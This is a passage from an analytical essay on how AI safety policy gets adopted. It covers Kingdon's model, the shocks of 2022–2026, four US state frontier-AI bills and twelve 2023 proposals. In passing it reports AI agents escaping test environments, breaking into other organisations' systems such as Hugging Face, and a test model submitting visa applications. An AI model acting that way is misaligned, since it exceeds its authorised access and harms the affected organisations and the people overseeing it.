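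Opponents of regulation can also use personal access. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks lobbied Trump in May 2026 against signing the first version of his order on frontier models, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Much as this view would predict, people Trump trusted reached him before he decided and changed the result, but they were arguing for less oversight.

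## The view that events and public concern drive adoption

The order that Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against existed only because Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, in April 2026. Within weeks, the White House was drafting a policy on frontier models. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that the June order was an "immense shift" in tone from an administration that had previously rejected AI safety as a concern.

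A third explanation of adoption generalises from episodes like this. In its strongest form, the claim is that well-drafted proposals and developers' willingness to accept them have little effect until a shock or a change in public opinion makes officials want a policy, and that governments then adopt within months proposals they had ignored for years.

### Kingdon's model

The best-known theory behind this view comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why officials suddenly took up some subjects after neglecting them for years, and he described three "streams" that run mostly independently of one another:

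- **Problems.** Officials start to see a condition as something they should fix, because of a crisis, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme.
- **Policies.** Specialists circulate and revise proposals, often for years. The survivors tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them.
- **Politics.** The public mood changes, organised groups gain or lose strength, or an election replaces the people in office.

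Major policy change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window. Advocates with a proposal ready then present it as the answer to the problem. They have to act quickly, because attention may fade or officials may take a small step and consider the matter dealt with.

The model is broader than the view that events drive adoption, because it also gives specialists a large role. It is hard to refute, since once a law has passed, someone can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political opening that came before it. A fairer test would be to list the shocks and set a time limit before looking at the decisions.

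### Shocks and decisions

Six events or runs of events since 2022 are the obvious candidates:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March to May 2023: the pause letter and the statement on extinction risk appeared.
- April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos and restricted access to it.
- July to September 2026: OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems.
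- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month described a surge in public attention.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both houses of Congress.

The table compares these with the nine instruments that make up most of the history, and with two federal actions from the autumn of 2026. It allows six months for a shock to take effect.

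| Decision | Date | Shock in the previous six months |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Yes: the extinction statement, five months earlier |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | No |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | No |
| Veto of SB 1047 | September 2024 | No |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | No |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | No |
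| June 2026 executive order | June 2026 | Yes: Mythos, about two months earlier |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Yes: Mythos, about three months earlier |
| White House accord with six companies | September 2026 | Yes: the agent incidents and the resignation |
| Federal demand that companies report incidents | October 2026 | Yes: the same, and a new Anthropic incident |

Five of the eleven decisions came within six months of a shock, about as many as chance would produce. The six-month periods after these shocks cover about 20 of the 48 months between ChatGPT's release and December 2026, or 42%, so random timing would put four or five of the eleven decisions in them.

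The kind of decision matters more than the number of matches. Four of the five matches were actions by the White House or its task force, which can move in weeks. Legislatures are slower, and six months may be too short for them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the law took more than three years to pass. Negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT had made those models famous. The shock therefore changed the Act a good deal, even though it is a miss in the table.

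This view explains SB 53 and RAISE less well. No AI accident or alarming new model appeared in the few months before either law. In California, SB 53 grew out of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the expert report he commissioned afterwards. New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, and the governor spent the following months negotiating a weaker version.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote left both states free to enact their laws, but it was not the kind of shock the view describes, and New York's legislature had already acted. ChatGPT may well have started a wave of public concern that took three years to produce laws, but if a shock can take that long to have an effect, almost any law will have been preceded by one.

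### Mythos and the voluntary order

Mythos should have been close to an ideal case for this view. The danger was concrete and concerned national security, and officials could act without waiting for Congress. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) described senior officials as alarmed around the clock for days after Anthropic previewed the model. The site is partisan and relied on unnamed insiders, so its account is weak evidence on its own, but the administration's willingness to use export controls against Mythos in June makes it easier to believe.

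The alarm still produced only a voluntary framework. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) linked the order to the vulnerabilities that models like Mythos had revealed, but described it as a way to put off deciding on rules. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico, which called the shorter review period in the signed version "the AI industry's latest victory".

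Lack of legal power explains some of this, since a president probably cannot create a licensing system alone. But Biden's order had required developers to report on large training runs, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry. Trump could probably have done the same, but his order asked for cooperation instead. If shocks determined how strong a policy is, his order should have been the stronger one, because the government had mostly forecasts and warnings to go on in 2023, while in 2026 it faced a model that could already do serious damage.

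The export controls complicate this comparison. They were binding on Anthropic, and by July the administration was dictating which companies could have access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Officials were alarmed enough to coerce particular companies, but they used a power they already had and did not write a rule for all developers. A proposal becomes law only if officials want a general rule as well as a quick remedy, and a shock may make the quick remedy more attractive.

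### The agent incidents

The disclosures that began in July led to a similar response. Basu described the White House accord of 29 September, which relied on industry self-regulation, as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The accord did at least reflect those failures, stating that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino noted that this wording followed disclosures by three of the six signatories. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

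The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord carries the risk Kingdon described, that a small step lets officials treat a problem as solved.

In October the administration went a little further. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the demand was prompted by an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

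At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk and planned a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after that meeting, to settle how the government should handle AI.

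These are the clearest cases of an event leading to a decision, because officials named the visa incident and acted within days or weeks. They also have the least legal force. Coxon's resignation is much harder to assess because it came in the same month as further incident disclosures and just before the accord, and its separate effect can't be isolated from dates alone.

### Long-standing public support

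If public opinion drove adoption, the United States should have had a federal law years ago. Majorities have favoured some control of AI for as long as pollsters have asked, under quite different wordings:

- In June 2018, GovAI's researchers asked 2,000 American adults whether AI and robots are technologies that require careful management. 82% agreed.
- In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI or that it would go too far. 58% chose not far enough and 21% too far.
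- In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

The 2018 question is easy to agree with because it presents careful management without any trade-off. Gallup's is more informative because it includes one. None of the three covered a particular measure, such as licences or outside audits, so they show a general wish for rules but give little evidence of which rules people want.

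Public concern about AI rose after ChatGPT's release. Pew has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in surveys of about 11,000 adults each, and then stayed at about half through 2025. The rise fits the timing of Executive Order 14110, but concern was flat afterwards, so it can't explain why California and New York acted in late 2025 rather than in 2024.

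The usual explanation for why popular AI safety proposals don't become law is that voters support them but don't care enough to punish politicians who fail to act. Polls from October 2026 support this. When the New York Times and Siena let voters name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as "the most important problem facing the US today". *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites both polls without sample sizes, and notes that AI still ranked above crime in the Times's battleground survey and above education in the Reuters one.

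In a later poll, by contrast, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on their choice for Congress, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*. Different questions explain most of this large gap. A voter can name only one most important issue but any number of major factors, and larger shares rated corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war that highly. The later poll also combined AI with data centers, so the 56% included people worried mainly about their electricity bills.

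### Did AI move votes in 2026?

Before the election, safety groups insisted that AI would affect the results, and industry-funded groups replied that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes. Hashim and colleagues thought the answer lay between these positions. They gave weight to how campaigns spent their money. The Democrats' House campaign committee included AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races, and technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising.

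Commentators still disagreed after the 2026 midterms about how much AI had affected the results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, written for Time, said that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) called AI "a newly prominent issue" among many that drove the results. WilmerHale and Hashim disagree less than they seem to, because an issue can be prominent in campaigns without changing who wins.

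The campaign groups' election records also don't settle whether public concern drives adoption. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most AI regulation, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in its last quarter before the vote (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It then lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered. Tomorrow Together, which supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centers, won all six of its races. But Tomorrow Together may have backed candidates who would have won anyway, and Leading the Future's defeat came in a Democratic landslide, so it is weak evidence of how voters view AI.

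Legislators' beliefs about the election may affect adoption more than voters' actual motives. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry money now. Representative Lori Trahan (2026) is already treating the result as a mandate, arguing in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

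It is less clear that voters asked for the safety community's proposals. WilmerHale found that the campaigns raised concerns about job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centers. These are the best direct evidence of how voters feel, but limiting where a company can build has little to do with testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect Democrats to need policies that people notice in their daily lives, and an audit of a safety framework is not such a policy. Public concern could therefore produce a lot of AI legislation without advancing most of the 2023 proposals.

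### When a policy passes and what it contains

A common reply to the events view is that shocks determine when governments act, but what they do depends on proposals prepared in advance. Kingdon similarly argued that presidents, legislators, the press and elections mostly determine which subjects get attention, while specialists mostly determine the options.

Several of the cases fit this view, though in each one officials under pressure turned to a kind of policy that had already been proposed or tried. The Biden White House wanted an executive order because of ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, and RAND's researchers had material ready for it. The Trump White House wanted early access to models because of Mythos, and the government's testing institute already had voluntary early-access agreements with developers. After the agent incidents, the new task force turned to incident reporting,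 which researchers had been recommending since at least 2020.

A shock also affects which of the prepared proposals officials choose. People feared Mythos as a hacking tool, and the June order's classified test covers only cyberattacks. The policy statement in the Federal Register (2026) concerns hardening computer systems, protecting American intellectual property and developing American AI. A shock involving a biological weapon, a danger researchers had also written about, would probably have led to a different test.

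A shock and a ready proposal are also not enough together. Licensing had a detailed text and interested senators in 2023, when public concern was rising fastest, and Hassett raised a similar idea in 2026, when the White House was most alarmed. Both attempts failed. Kingdon's model can reasonably account for this by counting the industry's opposition as part of the politics stream, but the explanation then relies on developers' resistance, and a shock is only one of several conditions for adoption.

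In 2024, Leicht advised postponing binding rules until the dangers were easier to see. They became much easier to see in 2026, but by early December there was still no binding federal rule for all frontier developers. The new Congress, which meets in January, will be a proper test of the advice. Hashim predicts that within the first few months of 2027 it will pass a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. The bill would include licensing, which has failed in every earlier attempt.

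Hashim's early count gave Democrats up to 56 senators and 261 representatives. If all of them voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority of senators block most bills. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A law with compulsory approval, passed over the objections of the leading developers, would be the strongest evidence so far that events and elections can overcome industry resistance. If Congress passes only a duty to publish safety frameworks and overrides stricter state laws, the shocks of 2026 will have affected when federal legislation passed far more than what it required.

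## Four state bills compared: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315

Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law, so the states offer the best evidence of what gets one enacted. Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois passed four such bills between August 2024 and May 2026. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 come close to a controlled comparison. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first on 29 September 2024 and signed the second exactly a year later. Illinois provides a different test because its legislature kept an audit requirement that California and New York had removed.

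### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls it the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for it together. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, they called its defeat a setback for responsible AI development around the world (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

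The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to California Compute. By August, Silicon Valley was opposing it loudly. OpenAI argued in a letter that the federal government should handle regulation and that companies would leave California if the bill passed (Fortune, 2024). Wiener replied that leaving would not help them, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. He added that under the bill, large developers would do what they had "already committed to doing" and test their models for catastrophic risks, according to a copy of his statement on Longterm Wiki.

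Companies had already committed to testing, as Wiener said, but not to the parts of the bill they disliked most. Phillips-Robins and Singer single out the new liability for critical harms, the shutdown duty and the requirement that cloud companies monitor their customers' AI work. Critics feared that the monitoring would amount to surveillance and, because some cloud companies also develop AI, would reveal business information to competitors.

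Not all developers opposed SB 1047. Anthropic worked with Wiener on amendments and told Newsom in August that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass it. Legislators had replaced a planned new regulator with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, to be appointed by the governor and legislature.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main objections:

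- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while small, specialised models became just as dangerous.
- It applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, without considering whether anyone was using that system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

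Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that a California-only law might be justified, especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom's first two objections did not predict what he later signed. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue, so it does even less about small, dangerous models. Its requirements don't depend on where a system is used either. Newsom may have changed his mind about scope, but it seems more likely that scope mattered less to him than the burden on companies. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had raised a similar concern when she thanked him for protecting small entrepreneurs and academics, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would already have exempted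 nearly all of them.

### The California report

Newsom asked for a report to address his third objection. He chose three people to lead it: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

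*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It set out eight principles, summed up as "trust but verify". It mainly argued that good policy can rest on evidence other than past harm, including simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

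Bommasani and colleagues drew on historical cases to argue that governments should use an industry's expertise but have somebody else check its claims. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research into their products, which weakened state efforts to protect consumers and led to years of costly litigation. Energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally while the public debate went on without that evidence. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives, but these cases led them to favour public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm. They accepted compute thresholds as imperfect but useful, provided officials could update or replace them.

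The report also included evidence that had emerged since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Google had found that one of its models was close to the danger level the company had set for cyberattacks. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Newsom had asked for evidence in 2024, and by June 2025 he had considerably more, much of it from the companies.

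The safety community had some influence on the report. Markus Anderljung, Bengio and Miles Brundage reviewed the draft. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about catastrophic AI risk, also reviewed it, as did about twenty others, so the report was not the work of a single network.

### SB 53

Wiener had already introduced a narrower version of SB 53, and in July 2025 he expanded it to require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. He left out the liability, shutdown and cloud provisions that had drawn most of the objections to SB 1047 a year earlier. The July draft would still have made companies publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, which Phillips-Robins and Singer noted no major developer was doing. Under the final law, large developers send the state confidential summaries instead.

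Some large companies and venture capital groups successfully lobbied to remove outside audits and raise the revenue threshold, according to DiFeliciantonio's (2025) Politico account of the negotiations, *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI*. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reported that lobbying had weakened the bill. But one change made it stricter. The July draft's reporting duty covered disasters that killed more than 100 people, while the final law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

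Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. Meta called the new law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, although neither had openly campaigned for it, according to Tech Policy Press. Trade groups whose members include some of these companies attacked it, which is another reason to be wary of mild public statements. According to a Project Liberty newsletter, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill because it feared that strict laws would hold back the next generation of AI companies.

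*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented SB 53 as a way to build public trust while AI companies continued to innovate. The law also called for a public computing cluster, which gave universities and start-ups a reason to like it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would have barred a large developer from releasing a model in New York if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or $1 billion in damage. It applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million in total on training.

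Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign the bill, veto it or negotiate changes. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and Hochul signed this one on those terms on 19 December. The amendment followed in January 2026 and she signed it in March, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. The amendment removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines by 90% and brought most of the definitions into line with California's. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

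Hochul presented the result as a benchmark shared with California while the federal government lagged behind. Sharing a benchmark is a good reason to align definitions, since a company can then use one set of documents in both states. It is a much weaker reason to drop the ban, because a developer could have obeyed both laws by following California's rules and withholding its most dangerous models from New York.

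### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois moved much faster. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's bill became public on 13 May 2026. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. All five votes against it came from Republican senators, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

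OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, as did Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI's support was a surprise because in April it had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic opposed that bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, later said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, a WIRED article. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice, presumably OpenAI, helped SB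 315.

The opposition came mostly from trade groups and focused on audits. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without any national standard or certification (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he could see nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then added rules on who could audit, what an audit had to include and how to protect trade secrets. They also delayed the audits by a year and stated that the law did not let private citizens sue. Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency had asked for changes, CNHI reported.

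Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, said audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. This is not a strong objection for now, because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need an audit. Kudon replied that AI companies were growing so quickly that $500 million was "actually not that much money". He also complained that the big companies were in effect regulating themselves, according to Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*. If he is right, an outside audit is one of the few parts of the law that would make self-regulation harder.

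Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, said legislators kept the audits because their research found enough firms to do the work, including small specialists and the large international accounting companies. In 2025, Illinois legislators were already considering a bill with annual outside audits, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

The audit requirement was also easier to accept than it sounds, because an auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, said a company could follow its framework completely and still release something dangerous. He wanted outside evaluators to judge the models themselves and whether they were ready for release, which would be closer to what safety researchers had proposed.

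### What survived

| Measure | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Incident reports | Required | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Outside audits | Required | Added, then removed | In an early version, then removed | Kept, from 2028 |
| Duty of care or limit on release | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Absent | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, then removed | Absent |
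| Ability to shut models down | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Kept | In an early version, then removed | Internal reporting duties kept; no individual right to sue |
| Highest fine | 30% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | Cut from $30 million to $3 million | $3 million |

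SB 1047 and RAISE both passed their legislatures with strong provisions that industry opposed. Governor Newsom then vetoed SB 1047 in California, and New York's governor weakened RAISE. After that veto, California legislators made concessions on SB 53 before it reached Newsom. Industry's influence over these bills therefore seems to have depended heavily on governors, who answer for the whole state's economy. Newsom's veto message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Illinois had less of an AI industry to lose, and Governor Pritzker said on the day SB 315 passed that he looked forward to signing it.

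### Federal attempts to block state laws

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried three times to stop or override them. The first attempt was the ten-year freeze that the House passed in a budget bill and the Senate rejected in July 2025. The threat did not stop New York's legislature from passing RAISE while the freeze was still pending. Wiener announced his expansion of SB 53 about a week after the Senate vote. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote at the time that state legislators believed they had a window in which to shape AI policy for the whole country. But the California report had come out only three weeks before his announcement, and it would have given Wiener reason to expand the bill even without the proposed freeze.

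President Trump made the second attempt on 11 December 2025, when he signed an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depended on the lawsuits and the funding threat. Hochul signed RAISE eight days later. In March 2026 the White House made a third attempt, recommending that Congress pass a national framework to override burdensome state laws. Illinois legislators introduced SB 315 less than two months later.

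None of the three attempts prevented a frontier AI law, and they probably helped state politicians argue for one. Pritzker said many people in Washington were "captive to special interests", and Edly-Allen said Illinois would not wait for Congress. Didech agreed with the White House that federal rules would be better. "The states shouldn't be doing this," he said, but Congress had not taken up the issue, according to the law firm Akerman. However, the politicians complained more about federal inaction than about federal threats, and they could have made the same argument if Washington had ignored the subject. The attempts may have sped up the state laws a little, but the dates alone are not enough to show this.

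There is better evidence that the federal fight made the laws more alike. The administration mainly argued that companies could not cope with 50 different sets of rules. States could weaken that argument by copying one another, and the leading developers wanted them to. Lehane called his plan "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would persuade a "critical mass" of large states to pass matching laws that the industry could accept, according to a May 2026 Politico report republished by the advocacy group Encode. Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York made up about 40% of the American AI market, so matching laws in those three would work much like a national standard.

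Matching laws helped safety advocates in states that might otherwise have passed nothing, but they also tended to limit each state to what California had accepted. In New York, this meant a weaker law. OpenAI has warned against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that would make the state laws diverge. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, proposed a federal framework that would be based on the three states' laws and would replace the states' own rules. If Congress agreed, today's modest laws could become the most that any state is allowed to require.

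OpenAI's list of essential provisions includes independent audits, though, so its version of the common standard became stricter after Illinois acted. Kudon had wanted all three states to follow the same framework in the first year of frontier AI laws, and complained that the audits departed from it. A common standard therefore discouraged states from going further on their own, but it could still become stricter when the leading developers supported a new requirement.

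### How the three explanations fare

Several things changed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. Wiener's second bill was much weaker, an expert report supported many of its provisions, AI models were more capable, and the Biden administration's AI rules were gone. DiFeliciantonio adds that Newsom and Wiener both had political reasons to finish a deal before the coming elections. Any of these could have changed the result, and because they happened together, we can't tell from comparing the two bills how much each contributed.

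The earlier bills also influenced the later ones, so the four cases are not independent. Wiener learned from his own defeat, Hochul borrowed from Wiener, and Illinois legislators started from both states' laws. All three states had Democratic governors, and the comparison leaves out bills that never reached a governor's desk. The four cases are therefore more useful for finding where an explanation fails than for confirming one.

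| Bill | Leading developers | Experts and advocates | Shock in the previous six months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favoured the final version | Strong support | None | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI and Meta welcomed the law | Strong support, and an official report | None | Signed without audits |
| RAISE | Industry resisted the early versions; OpenAI welcomed the final law | Support for stronger versions | None | Signed after the governor weakened it |
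| SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it | Secure AI helped to shape it | Mythos | Signed with audits |

Developers' consent fits the results best. The one bill that OpenAI openly opposed failed, and the three that OpenAI and Anthropic could accept became law. Consent fits the legislatures' votes less well, since they passed both SB 1047 and the strong version of RAISE despite industry opposition. Industry opposition also had different results in different states. TechNet and the American Innovators Network failed to stop the audit requirement in Illinois, whereas companies and investors had persuaded California to drop a similar one. The most obvious difference is that OpenAI publicly supported the Illinois bill. This suggests that the largest developers' views matter more than those of the industry as a whole, although one case is weak evidence.

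A forecaster who relied on company positions in mid-2025 would have expected Illinois to drop its audits too, so the companies' later consent needs explaining. By 2026, METR had already reviewed several Anthropic reports, so Anthropic was familiar with outside checks. OpenAI had a new reason to support state bills because it hoped to turn them into federal law. The audits also left the companies in control of their releases, since an Illinois auditor can only check a framework that the developer wrote.

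Experts and advocates supported all four bills, so their support cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. It better explains what the bills contained. The California report recommended disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, and SB 53 included the first three. In Illinois, Secure AI and the sponsors argued for the audit clause and helped fix the gaps that Curran had found. Without them, the bill might not have included the clause that OpenAI supported.

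The view that events drive adoption fits two of the four bills, since SB 1047 failed without a shock and SB 315 passed soon after one. But California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted RAISE in a quiet period. Californians were not clearly demanding action either. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

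Didech mentioned Mythos when Pritzker signed the Illinois law, along with an attack on a water utility and a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired. Alarm over AI may well have helped the bill pass both chambers in two weeks with hardly any opposition. Fear of a hacking model seems less likely to explain why legislators chose annual audits of company paperwork, which they had been considering for more than a year.

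Events may matter more through their effect on the companies. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI endorsed further safety requirements in California and called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules, according to Forkast. The incident came too late to affect the Illinois vote, and OpenAI had already begun to support state laws. But if an embarrassing failure can make a leading developer accept a stricter rule, a law passed that way could count as evidence for both the consent view and the events view.

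## A test on twelve proposals listed in April 2023

The comparison of state bills left out proposals that never reached a governor, and choosing proposals from memory can also leave out failures. Anyone who compiles a list today will remember incident reporting, because it became law, but may well forget emergency power switches for data centers. The safety community would then look more successful than it was, and any feature the adopted proposals shared could look like the reason they were adopted. A list written before the outcomes were known avoids this problem because it includes the proposals that later failed.

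Muehlhauser published a list of twelve ideas for US policy in April 2023. He worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares, and he presented the ideas as his own tentative opinions. He wrote that nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail to implement immediately. He also wrote that none was original to him, so the list is a reasonable sample of what his network was discussing that spring.

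The list is incomplete. Muehlhauser deliberately left out export controls on chips, which the United States already had, along with subsidies, new international institutions and a national research cloud. He guessed that a research cloud would be unhelpful because it would let more people train dangerously large models, yet SB 53 later called for a public computing cluster. The list also lacks safety frameworks, the proposal that spread furthest, because METR did not describe them until five months later. Using a fixed list makes it harder to overlook proposals that failed, but it can leave out successful ones that nobody had thought of when it was written.

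### The twelve verdicts

A binding rule counts here whether it is federal or from a single state. This standard is generous, because Muehlhauser was mainly thinking of national policy.

| | Idea | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export controls on frontier models | Not adopted | Controls on two Anthropic models lasted 18 days |
| 2 | Security features on advanced chips | Practised | Nvidia offers tracking software, but no law requires it |
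| 3 | Tracking of advanced chips and licences for large clusters | Not adopted | Neither exists as a general rule |
| 4 | Tracking of frontier models and licences to develop them | Not adopted | No law requires a licence |
| 5 | Strict information security for frontier models | Weakened | Developers choose their own standard |
| 6 | Safety testing, partly by an independent auditor | Weakened | Developers test under their own frameworks |
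| 7 | Funding for specific kinds of safety research | Weakened | Federal programmes are broader than he asked |
| 8 | Funding for defensive security research | Adopted | Federal agencies pay for it |
| 9 | Antitrust safe harbour for safety work | Not adopted | Congress has not passed one |
| 10 | Incident reporting | Adopted | California requires it |
| 11 | Clear liability for developers | Weakened | California removed one defence |
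| 12 | Rapid shutdown of clusters and training runs | Not adopted | No law requires it |

That makes two ideas adopted, four weakened, one practised and five not adopted.

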